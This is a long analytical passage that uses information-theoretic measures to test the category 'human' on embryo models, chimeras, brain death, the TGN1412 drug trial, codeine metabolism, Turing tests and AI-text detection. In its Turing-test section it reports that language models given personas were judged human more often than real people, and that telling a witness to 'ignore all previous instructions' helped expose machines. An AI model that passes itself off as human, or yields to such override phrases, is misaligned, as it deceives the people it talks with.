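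Some laboratories hope to make a model that no test could distinguish from an embryo. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* observes that such a model would differ from an embryo only in its origin. A law based on fertilisation would then exclude something that could grow into a child.

### Human–animal chimeras

A chimera contains cells from two different organisms. In *Chimeric contribution of human extended pluripotent stem cells to monkey embryos* (2021), researchers injected human stem cells into six-day-old macaque embryos. According to Drug Target Review's *Scientists generate human-monkey chimeric embryos*, each embryo received 25 human cells, and a day later 132 embryos contained them. After ten days, 103 of the embryos were still developing, but by day 19 only three were alive. The researchers never transferred any of the embryos to a uterus.

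A fluorescent label showed which cells were human, but there was no such clear answer to whether the embryo was human. Membership in the category is a variable about whole individuals, and the parts of this individual gave conflicting evidence about it. A larger sample solved the problem of bacteria and red blood cells in an ordinary body, but here it would only measure the mixture more precisely.

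Later work has confined human cells mostly to one organ. In 2023 a team in Guangzhou disabled two genes that pig embryos need to form kidneys, then added human stem cells to form them instead. After up to 28 days in surrogate sows, the early kidneys consisted of 50 to 60% human cells, while the brain and spinal cord contained very few. Most people would call these embryos pigs, just as they would call someone with a transplanted pig kidney human, though someone who examined only the kidney might classify either one differently.

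People therefore seem to give some organs more weight than others, and so do ISSCR's rules. ISSCR recommends that researchers target particular organs, requires extra expertise to review work that puts human cells in an animal's nervous system, and forbids breeding between chimeras that might produce human eggs or sperm. It also prohibits transferring a mixed embryo to a human or ape uterus, regardless of which species supplies most of the embryo's cells. But when redundancy is measured over equal blocks of tissue, a cubic millimetre of brain counts as much as a cubic millimetre of kidney.

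### Brain death and emulation

In most countries, doctors may declare a patient dead when the brain has permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator keeps the rest of the body going. The heart still beats, the kidneys make urine and wounds heal. In Georgia in 2025, doctors delivered a live baby from a woman they had declared brain-dead about four months earlier.

The criteria for brain death differ between countries. British doctors test for the loss of brainstem function, which removes the capacity for consciousness and for breathing. The model law that most US states follow requires the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain". But in many patients who pass the standard bedside tests for brain death, part of the brain, the hypothalamus, still releases a hormone that controls how much water the kidneys retain. Critics argue that these patients do not meet the legal definition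 of death. Four US medical societies agreed in 2023 that doctors could declare death despite this activity. That year, the commission that drafts the model law suspended work on a revision because its members could not agree.

Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old whom doctors in California declared brain-dead in 2013, was legally alive in New Jersey, which lets families object to such a declaration on religious grounds. Her body went through puberty there before her heart stopped in 2018.

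Her genome, anatomy and descent were all human, and nobody on either side doubted that she was human. They disagreed about whether she was alive, which is a separate variable. Brain death becomes a problem for the category "human" only when the word means "someone who is still alive", as it often does in moral arguments.

Whole-brain emulation is the hypothetical copying of a person's brain into software in enough detail that the software responds as the person would. It would reverse the pattern of HeLa, because the behaviour would remain without the genome or the body. By 2025, researchers had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Nobody has emulated a whole mouse brain, let alone a human brain with its 86 billion neurons.

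Unlike a language model that imitates people, an emulation would reproduce the mechanism behind one particular person's behaviour. On Hull's account it would still not be human, because it would have no place in the network of biological descent. Someone who cares about humans because of what they think and feel might well disagree.

### What an average error hides

| Case | Genome | Anatomy | Development | Descent | Behaviour |
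|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeLa cells | Human sequence, too many chromosomes | Single cells | None | One woman's tumour | Like a microbe's |
| Five-day embryo | Human | Hollow ball of cells | Begun, often fails | Human parents | None |
| Complete mole | Human, all from the father | Placental tissue only | No fetus | Human egg and sperm | None |
| Blastoid | Human | Like a five-day embryo | Stops early | Donated cells, no fertilisation | None |
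| Human–monkey embryo | Both | Macaque embryo with human cells | Few survived to day 19 | Both | None |
| Brain-dead patient | Human | Human | Human | Human parents | Reflexes at most |
| Emulated person | None | None | None of its own | Copied from a person | Human |

These cases hardly affect the redundancy error, because it is an average:

H(Λ|X) = Σₓ P(x) × H(Λ|X = x).

Each possible observation x adds to the error the uncertainty it leaves, multiplied by how often it occurs. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a case of this kind, and the signs leave its membership completely open, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. All such cases together add 0.0001 bits to the error. In the toy test, ordinary misreadings added 0.08 bits, 800 times as much. "Human" can therefore pass the test easily even if the signs don't settle whether a blastoid is human.

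The theorem about two minds has the same gap. Suppose Alice counts anything with a human genome as human, and Bob counts only things that also have a human body. If their verdicts differ in one case in 10,000, knowing Bob's verdict leaves at most 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Both verdicts can be excellent natural latents even if Alice and Bob disagree about every embryo and every dish of HeLa cells. Likewise, an AI system could agree with people about all 8 billion living humans and still take either side on these cases.

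Alice and Bob may know everything about a HeLa cell and still disagree, because they are using two different variables that usually have the same value. Better instruments would not resolve this disagreement, though they would remove most of the misreadings in the toy test.

How rare the difficult cases are also depends on how we sample. With about 130 million births a year, and a third of fertilised eggs surviving the third week, people must conceive at least 390 million embryos a year. At any moment, perhaps 15 million of them are less than two weeks old, or about one for every 500 living people. Including them adds at most 0.002 bits of error. But if we sample from everything that begins as a fertilised human egg, about two thirds never get past the third week, so early embryos are the typical case. Research ethics committees are among the people who most need the category, and they also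 see an unusual sample. If the signs don't settle membership in 40% of a committee's files, the error there is at least 0.4 bits, and the category fails for that committee.

Technology could make other cases common. If emulated people were as numerous as biological ones, human behaviour would no longer be good evidence of a human genome. The natural latent would then have to include both behaviour and genome, just as it had to combine species and age when the toy test included juveniles.

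Requiring a small error for every possible observation, not just on average, would be too strict a test of whether a concept is natural. A single complete mole would be enough to disqualify "human", and hardly any everyday concept would pass. Such a requirement is closer to what a court needs, though.

### Clusters and verdicts

In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that "dog" means the statistics of a cluster, not a dividing surface with every dog on one side. Those statistics can be precise even if some animals lie at the cluster's edge. This is their reply to the argument that three-legged dogs and cars without wheels make precise definitions impossible.

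This reply defends the species profile well, since adding a few thousand blastoids to a sample of 8 billion people would not noticeably change the typical human genome, anatomy or lifespan. It also explains why arguments about HeLa can feel empty. We can use what biologists know about human proteins to predict whether a toxin will kill the cells, and we can infer that they feel no pain because they have no nervous system. Once we have those facts, learning whether HeLa "is human" adds nothing to either prediction, so the earlier measure, I(Q;H|D), is zero.

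But a hospital has to decide whether to turn off a ventilator, and a laboratory has to know whether it may keep a culture for a fifteenth day. Neither can decide from the statistics of a cluster. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues note that scientists who move between countries may have to abandon their work because the legal definition of an embryo changes at the border. They also argue that an embryo matters in law only because it can become a person, so the definition should depend on that potential. The cluster reply doesn't help here, because it defends the category's statistical profile, while legal decisions depend on whether a particular case belongs to the category.

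The law can still draw a sharp line where biology has none, as it does when it sets adulthood at 18. A good line usually follows some other variable that matters to the decision, such as whether an embryo can still become twins, whether it has the potential to be born or whether it can feel anything. Each variable would need its own test for redundancy, and the embryo models show that potential might fail. Guidelines can also avoid a single line. The ISSCR asks for review in proportion to a model's complexity and prohibits only a few acts outright, such as transferring a model to a uterus.

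Choosing among these variables is an ethical decision. Lewis and Holm make this point about animal experiments, which can show what a human embryo model might do but not whether a committee should permit it. They want the ISSCR to state the ethical reasons for its limits. In Britain, where a review of the 14-day rule is under way, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* describes asking members of the public to consider different approaches to governing embryo research.

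## Predicting how a patient responds to a drug

A drug's effect on the body doesn't depend on legal definitions, as the time a laboratory may keep an embryo can. A drug acts on receptors and enzymes, and knowing that a patient is human helps a doctor only because it is evidence about those receptors and enzymes. If facts about physiology replace the category anywhere, they should do so in medicine. In the measure from the toy test, I(Q;H) is the information membership alone gives about the answer, and I(Q;D|H) is what the physiological details add. I(Q;H|D) is what membership adds once the details are known, and it should be zero if physiology replaces the category.

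### Six volunteers in London

TGN1412 is an antibody that binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally also need a signal through another receptor before they respond, but TGN1412 could activate them almost by itself. TeGenero, a small German company, hoped the drug would treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis by multiplying regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. Similar antibodies had worked well in rats and mice.

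TGN1412 binds poorly to the CD28 of rodents, so the company tested its safety in macaques, whose CD28 it binds as strongly as human CD28. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the monkeys tolerated weekly doses of up to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. Levels of some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals, rose moderately, but none of the monkeys became ill.

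Sims explains in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* how the company derived a human dose from the 50 mg/kg that macaques had tolerated. Adjusted for body size, that corresponds to about 16 mg/kg in a person, which the usual tenfold safety factor reduces to 1.6 mg/kg. The company chose an even lower dose of 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the macaque dose.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of salt water. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) treated the six who received the drug in intensive care and describe what happened to them in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Severe headaches began after about an hour, and blood pressure fell after about four. By eight hours, the median count of lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells,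 had dropped by 97%. Within a day all six had damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They were having a cytokine storm, a massive release of inflammatory signals. They spent 4 to 21 days in intensive care, and all survived.

Sims calculates that the dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the CD28 receptors on the men's T cells. Seven milligrams in 2.5 litres of plasma gives about 20 antibody molecules for every receptor. Such a dose may be reasonable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 switches its receptor on. A starting dose based on the lowest dose likely to have any effect would have been about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

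### "Human" before and after the explanation

Suppose equal numbers of people and macaques receive 0.1 mg/kg, and the query Q is whether a cytokine storm follows. If every person reacts and no macaque does, I(Q;H) is 1 bit. Six volunteers are too few to establish that everyone reacts, since all six would react about 5% of the time even if only 60% of people were susceptible. If 60% of people and no macaques reacted, I(Q;H) would be 0.40 bits.

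The details available in 2006 did not distinguish the two species. The dose per kilogram and the strength of binding were the same. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) reports the CD28 sequence from 25 macaques, and the whole outer part of the receptor was identical to the human one. This contradicts a claim, repeated by Attarwala, that the part of CD28 to which the antibody binds differs slightly between macaques and people. The monkeys' T cells still did not respond to TGN1412. Someone who knew all of this would still have gained the full bit of information from learning whether the subject was human.

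Nobody could use that bit before the trial, because no human had taken the drug. Afterwards, "human" was the best predictor available. A doctor could infer, without knowing why, that a seventh volunteer would be in danger.

In 2010, Richard Stebbings's group traced the storm to effector memory T cells, which have responded to an infection before and react quickly to the next one. As Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016) recount, the relevant group of these cells carries CD28 in people but loses it in macaques. The antibody therefore had nothing to bind to on those cells in the monkeys.

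Now let D be whether those cells carry CD28. I(Q;H|D) falls to zero, as expected, but so does I(Q;D|H), because the receptor and the species always vary together in a population of people and macaques. We therefore can't tell from these values alone which one is responsible.

We can separate them using baboons, which keep CD28 on these memory cells, as people do. Baboon cells also release inflammatory cytokines in response to a similar antibody, though less than human cells do. Nobody seems to have given TGN1412 to live baboons. If we assume they would react as people did, equal numbers of all three species give the last row below.

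| Population | Details, D | I(Q;H) | I(Q;D\|H) | I(Q;H\|D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and macaques | Dose, binding, CD28 sequence | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| People and macaques | CD28 on effector memory cells | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| People, macaques and baboons | CD28 on effector memory cells | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |

Once baboons are included, membership provides only about a quarter of the information, and the receptor provides all of it.

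Experiments with mice support the same conclusion. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* (2016) reports that mice carrying human immune cells, but ordinary in nearly every other respect, released human cytokines when they received the antibody. Ordinary laboratory mice are also a poor test because laboratories keep them free of specific disease-causing microbes, and without exposure to infections they do not develop effector memory T cells. Part of the apparent difference between species therefore comes from how the animals have lived.

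CD28 is probably only part of the mechanism. According to *Living in LALA land* (2024), the antibody also had to engage other receptors through its stem, the Fc region, and researchers seem to have underestimated this. If those receptors also differ between species, I(Q;H|D) stays above zero until we add them to D.

The response also depends on dose. The company TheraMAB later bought TGN1412 and gave it to new volunteers, starting at 0.1% of the 2006 dose and rising to 7% (7 micrograms per kilogram). Tyrsin and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, report no release of inflammatory cytokines at any of these doses. The volunteers in both trials were human, so being human can't explain why only the first group became ill.

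### Codeine and CYP2D6

All six men reacted to TGN1412 in much the same way, but responses to codeine, a common painkiller, differ in important ways from person to person. *Pharmacogenomics and Opioid Efficacy in Sickle Cell Disease* (2026) explains that a liver enzyme, CYP2D6, converts codeine to morphine. The gene for this enzyme has more than 100 functionally distinct versions. Poor metabolisers have no working copy, so they make almost no morphine and get no pain relief. Ultrarapid metabolisers usually have extra working copies, and a standard dose can give them enough morphine to stop their breathing.

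*Molecular Basis of Cancer Pain Management* (2019) describes a cancer patient with pneumonia who took codeine for a cough and went into respiratory arrest. Doctors saved the patient with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, and a genetic test showed that the patient was an ultrarapid metaboliser. Children have died this way, as have breastfed babies whose mothers were ultrarapid metabolisers.

*The Pharmacogenomics of Opioid Response in Cancer Pain* (2026) estimates that 5 to 10% of Europeans are poor metabolisers and 1 to 5% are ultrarapid, but up to 28% of people in some Ethiopian populations are ultrarapid. *The Metabolization Profile of the CYP2D6 Gene in Amerindian Populations* (2020) reports that the ultrarapid share in the populations it covers ranges from 1% in the United States to 9% in Mexico.

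Take a clinic where 7% of patients are poor metabolisers and 3% are ultrarapid. The query is whether a standard dose will produce too little morphine, too much or roughly the right amount. If the gene settles the answer, the uncertainty is

−0.07 log₂ 0.07 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.90 log₂ 0.90 ≈ 0.56 bits.

Every patient is human, so I(Q;H) is zero and the gene provides all 0.56 bits. If the clinic also treated animals, some patients would not be human, but a doctor who knew that a patient was human would still lack the same 0.56 bits. The figure is fairly small only because nine patients in ten respond roughly as expected.

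Knowing a patient's ancestry improves the guess a little. Suppose half the patients come from a population where 3% are ultrarapid and half from one where 28% are. The uncertainty about whether a given patient is ultrarapid is then 0.62 bits. Knowing the patient's ancestry reduces it by 0.10 bits. A perfect genetic test eliminates it, so ancestry adds no further information once the test result is known. The gene therefore screens off ancestry here, much as the receptor screened off species.

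Real tests are less conclusive, partly because some antidepressants block the enzyme, so a patient with normal genes can respond like a poor metaboliser. Enzyme activity also varies continuously, and experts draw the lines between classes in different places. *PharmFreq* (2024) counts someone with one normal and one broken copy of the gene as an intermediate metaboliser, but the cut-offs in the cancer pain review would make the same person normal.

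The Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium, which writes gene-based prescribing guidelines, firmly recommends that patients at either extreme, poor and ultrarapid metabolisers, avoid codeine. Intermediate metabolisers can start on the standard dose, but doctors should check whether it works.

### Scaling a dose by body size

The step from 50 to 16 mg/kg for TGN1412 relied on a formula based mainly on body weight. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) gives the standard version. A company finds the highest dose that causes no significant harm in each species it tests. It converts each dose to a human equivalent, normally chooses the lowest, and divides it by a safety factor of at least 10.

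The conversion assumes that a safe total dose rises in proportion to the surface of the body, which grows roughly as weight to the power 0.67. A safe dose per kilogram therefore falls as animals get larger:

human dose in mg/kg = animal dose in mg/kg × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^0.33.

The FDA rounds this to a standard factor for each species: 0.08 for a mouse, 0.16 for a rat, 0.32 for a macaque and 0.54 for a dog. These factors do not depend on kinship. A marmoset has the same factor as a rat, a macaque the same as a rabbit, and a baboon the same as a dog. A 20 kg child also needs a different conversion from an adult, although both are human. For drugs that follow this rule, body size, a continuous variable, provides much of the information that the species label would, and it also captures differences within a species.

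The exponent used to scale doses by body weight is partly a choice. For a set of cancer drugs, an exponent of 0.75 fitted the highest tolerable doses better than 0.67. Using 0.75 would nearly double the human equivalent dose calculated from a 20-gram mouse. The FDA kept 0.67 because it gives lower and therefore safer starting doses.

The safety factor allows for differences between people and animals other than weight. People may have more of a receptor or metabolise the drug differently, and animals can't report symptoms such as headaches. Dividing by 10 therefore allows for I(Q;H|D) being above zero when D is little more than a weight and a safe dose in animals.

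For TGN1412 that allowance was far too small. FDA's guidance makes an exception for very large proteins given directly into the blood, including antibodies like TGN1412, and converts their doses by body weight alone. By that rule, the human equivalent of the monkeys' dose would have been the full 50 mg/kg, and a safety factor of 10 would have allowed a first dose of 5 mg/kg, 50 times what the men received. Reducing the monkeys' dose to the 0.001 mg/kg that Sims recommends would have required a factor of 50,000. FDA did advise larger factors for new kinds of target, but no smooth function of weight can show that a receptor is missing from one kind of cell.

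The formula also leaves out time. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, seemed safe in mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks at a hundred times the human dose. In the 13th week of a later trial, a patient's liver began to fail. Attarwala reports that five patients died and two more survived only because they received liver transplants. When researchers then gave the drug to infected woodchucks for longer, the animals began to show similar damage to their mitochondria after about 12 weeks. The first animal tests missed this damage partly because they were too short.

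### Chips and computer models

If mechanisms can replace the species label in practice, regulators should be able to approve trials without animal tests. The FDA moved in that direction on 21 September 2026, when it issued a rule clarifying that companies can use non-animal methods where appropriate to test a drug's safety before giving it to people (FDA, 2026). The rule replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests", a term Congress put into law in December 2022 (Rise for Animals, *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In*, 2026). Animal studies still count as nonclinical tests, but the new definition also names cell tests, computer models and organ chips, which are small devices that keep living cells in conditions like those inside an organ.

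Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) points out that the standard of evidence has not changed, so developers must still show the FDA that each alternative method is reliable. The financial incentive to replace animals is large, because a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, or as much as $7.2 million in total.

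The leading candidate is a liver chip made by Emulate. In a study of 27 drugs, it flagged 87% of those that damage the human liver and none of the safe ones. If half of all candidate drugs were toxic and the chip did equally well on them, its result would provide about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether a drug is toxic. A drug that passed would still have about a 12% chance of being toxic. In September 2026 Emulate submitted the chip for the last stage of FDA qualification, which would let companies rely on it for a defined purpose without having to justify it again each time. The FDA has not yet qualified it.

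The chip's cells are human, so it is weaker evidence against the category than it appears. Emulate's designers did not have to list every way a human liver differs from a dog's, because the cells already have those differences. The chip replaces the whole animal, but its designers still use the category "human" to choose the cells. Computer models are a purer test of whether knowing the mechanism is enough. But a model of TGN1412 could have predicted the cytokine storm only if its builders had already known to include CD28 on effector memory cells.

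Tests on human cells can also give misleading results. TGN1412 passed tests on human white blood cells before the trial because T cells taken from the blood barely respond to the dissolved antibody. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) reports that human white cells released large amounts of cytokines once researchers fixed the antibody to a surface. Tyrsin and colleagues describe another solution, crowding the cells together for two days before the test. This restores a weak background signal that T cells receive in tissue but lose in the bloodstream. All these tests used human cells, but the result depended on the state of the cells.

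Regulators and companies are cautious about reducing animal testing. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (2026) reports that the plan has had some effect in its first year but faces difficulties with scale and differing rules abroad. In RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* (2026), drug companies and laboratory animal groups ask the FDA for freedom to decide when cancer drugs still need animal studies.

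### When a doctor still needs the category

A doctor can't replace "human" with the relevant mechanism if nobody knows the mechanism, as was the case with TGN1412 for four years and is common with side effects. A trial of a few thousand people can support prescriptions for millions of others because two large random groups of people respond in nearly the same way, whether or not anyone can explain the response. But the groups must be comparable. The six men in London were healthy and aged 19 to 34, so a drug that had proved harmless in them might still have harmed a pregnant woman or someone with failing kidneys.

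The category is also hard to replace when many mechanisms matter at once. Suppose a drug's effect depends on 20 separate steps, such as absorption, transport, breakdown by enzymes and binding to receptors, and each has an independent 95% chance of working the same way in people as in a test animal. The chance that all 20 match is 36%. If researchers check ten of the steps and find that they match, the chance that the other ten also match is 60%. A trial in people covers all 20 steps without anyone having to list them.

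For a patient in pain, the doctor therefore starts from what happened to other people who took codeine. A CYP2D6 test then shows whether this patient is likely to be an exception, but only because researchers have already observed how people with each version of the gene respond.

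## People known only by what they do or send

Someone who receives a message has only the message to go on and no body to examine. The observables are words, choices and signals, and the latent variable is again mostly membership in the category "human". Whether these observables show that the sender is human depends on what else can produce them. Until a few years ago, almost nothing except people wrote fluent text, so a well-written letter was nearly decisive evidence of a human author.

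### Turing's game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which one is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe a version they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 paid participants online. Each participant played the interrogator four times and the human witness four times. In each game, the interrogator chatted with the human witness and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes.

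The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules. In the plainer version of the instructions, the researchers told a model that it was in a Turing test and should seem human, and gave it some background such as recent news. In the persona version, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 185 of 254 games. They identified the real person only 27% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. The students did somewhat better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

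Jones and Bergen ran a replication with 205 new online participants and 15-minute games to check whether five minutes was too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

| Machine witness | Length of game | Share of games in which interrogators judged it human | Information in one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 0.22 bits |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 0.06 bits |
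| LLaMa 3.1, persona | 5 minutes | 56% | 0.01 bits |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 0.02 bits |

The last column shows how much information a verdict gives about which of the two is human, out of a possible 1 bit. If interrogators pick the machine as the human in a share p of games, a verdict provides 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A verdict that is wrong 73% of the time is as informative as one that is right 73% of the time, because anyone who knows the pattern can reverse it. Interrogators therefore noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it, while LLaMa came closer to being indistinguishable from real people.

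Jones and Bergen think this happens because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, more than any other approach. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models are trained on so much text about both. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few did either.

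A separate group has since run the game in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish because models see less of it in training and its everyday spoken form differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. They were wrong most often when they relied on style, and they cited colloquial Finnish more than any other sign of a person. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be nearly two thirds.

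Humans seem easier to tell from machines when they speak. According to *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. Nine AI models that attempted the same task averaged 45%.

### What the words still contain

Like a fragment of a picture, a text may contain signs of its source that human judges miss. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how much a text reveals about its source and how much judges notice. The researchers collected short answers to questions about characters in stories, some from people and some from GPT models, and showed more than 3,800 human judges one of each.

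Human judges did worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. Their sensitivity, a measure on which 0 is chance, fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to pick out the AI's answer and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the person's. But a simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source in 92.5% of GPT-5 pairs, compared with 98.3% of GPT-4 pairs. A pair of answers therefore contains at least 0.62 bits of information about which one is human. When GPT-5 was the judge, it used these clues much better than people did.

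In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's conversations. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these games, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right in 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, but its accuracy fell from 96% without the persona to 59% with it. GPTZero was equally accurate with or without the persona and did badly only on ELIZA, where it was right 59% of the time. Claude recognised ELIZA in every game. GPTZero had apparently learned how language models write rather than how people write.

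Some people can also use the information. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes five people who regularly wrote with language models and whose majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. However, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy, close to guessing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell human from machine writing, based on 2,318 judgments of news items, but about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to show much.

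Detectors have often failed on unfamiliar material. The classifiers in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) were nearly perfect on the collection they were trained on and much worse on other subjects or generators. The newest general-purpose models seem to have largely overcome this problem without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

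If half of all documents came from people, a detector with those error rates would leave about 0.10 bits of uncertainty about whether a document's author was human. Each trait in the toy test with humans and chimpanzees left 0.08 bits, so a whole document, typically several hundred words long, is about as good a sign of being human as one of those invented faces or stretches of DNA. The 0.10 figure excludes mixed cases, in which a person has the ideas and a model writes or polishes the prose. The best detection model detected the machine's part in only 81% of those. Detection is probably also harder when a model's text is meant to pass as a person's.

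### New writers change the clusters

Suppose that messages come equally often from people and from machines, and that 99% of the people but only 1% of the machines write fluently. Knowing whether a message is fluent then reduces the uncertainty about whether its sender is human from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. If 99% of the machines also learn to write fluently, knowing this doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. People and the meaning of "human" have not changed. Redundancy depends on what else exists, so engineers can remove it by building something new.

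Extinction made people a more distinct group by leaving a gap between them and chimpanzees. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters when plotted by their features. People can change the clusters by building enough vehicles of new kinds, but, as with a country's laws, the world itself has to change.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the share of web pages containing text that a model wrote or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. They analysed more than 5 million pages that a web archive had collected since 2019. The share was about 12% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and over 27% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses.

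When nearly every page was written by humans, few readers had any use for the category "human-written", as in the hospital where nearly every patient was human. When 24% of pages contain machine text, whether a given page does has an entropy of 0.80 bits. Machine writing made fluency useless as evidence of a human author, but it also gave people a reason to ask who had written something.

Text now falls into finer clusters than "human" and "machine". In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It did much worse with other companies' models and attributed nearly all the texts from the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Anthropic. Some companies train their models on the output of others, which may pass on a style much as parents pass on DNA.

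Among humans, the finest cluster is one person. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference that had never been public. Without a list of candidates, the model named the author of 55% of 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people. Identifying one of 3,342 equally likely people takes about 11.7 bits, while knowing whether the author is human gives at most 1 bit. The natural latent over several texts by one author is therefore closer to "this individual" than to "human", as it was over the organs of one body.

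A reader can tell who wrote a text only if they have something to compare it with. Opus 5.5 read 91 stories by people it did not know and named none of the writers.

Style may not identify individuals forever. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues to tell it from the real person in a chat. They succeeded in 13 of 20 rounds. This result is consistent with guessing, but also with being right 80% of the time, so the experiment was too small to settle whether the imitation worked. Fluent writing is no longer evidence that a person wrote a message, and if such systems become good and common, a familiar style will no longer be evidence that a particular friend wrote it.

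### Centaur and the prediction of choices

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices, a narrower kind of behaviour than conversation. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a data set of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and category learning. The transcripts record more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Given an experiment's instructions and a participant's earlier choices, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

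Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices more accurately than the untrained Llama did and, in nearly every experiment, more accurately than the models psychologists had designed for that task. On average it left about 0.63 bits of uncertainty about each choice, compared with about 0.81 for the specialised models and 0.84 for Llama.

Centaur still predicted people's choices well when a game about spaceships became one about flying carpets, and when a game with two slot machines gained a third. It also predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, though its training data contained no such problems.

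Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur captures how the mind works. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where most people manage about seven, and that it gave reaction times of a millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found that Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices well when they removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. It seems to have relied on patterns in the earlier choices instead of understanding the task. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour diverged from people's when it had to complete whole experiments without a real participant's choices to follow.

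These objections matter a lot for a new kind of task, where Centaur may respond in ways no human would, but less if the only aim is to predict the next choice of someone whose earlier choices are available.

The conditional mutual information I(Q;H|D) measures how much "human" adds to such a prediction, where Q is the next choice, H is whether the chooser is human, and D is the record of earlier choices together with the model's forecast. Everyone in Psych-101 is human, so in that population H doesn't vary and I(Q;H|D) is zero. This result is trivial because the researchers collected choices only from humans, and a fair test would also have to include other kinds of chooser.

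Binz and colleagues made one such comparison, in a game that involved predicting other players' strategies. Centaur correctly predicted people about 64% of the time, but artificial players with matched statistics only about 35% of the time. The category "human" is built into the model, so someone using its forecasts would benefit from knowing whether a player was human.

A long enough record can make up for this. In an invented example, a player is equally likely to be a person or a program. After a win, people repeat their choice 80% of the time and the program always does. Before anyone has seen the player act, knowing whether it is a person provides about 0.11 bits of information about whether it will repeat a winning choice. After 20 wins, a person has almost certainly switched at least once, which the program never does, so being told which one is playing adds less than 0.01 bits on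 average. The behaviour has screened off the category, but only for this game. If the same player starts a different game, "human" becomes useful again, because it lets us predict the player's behaviour from what psychologists have observed other people do.

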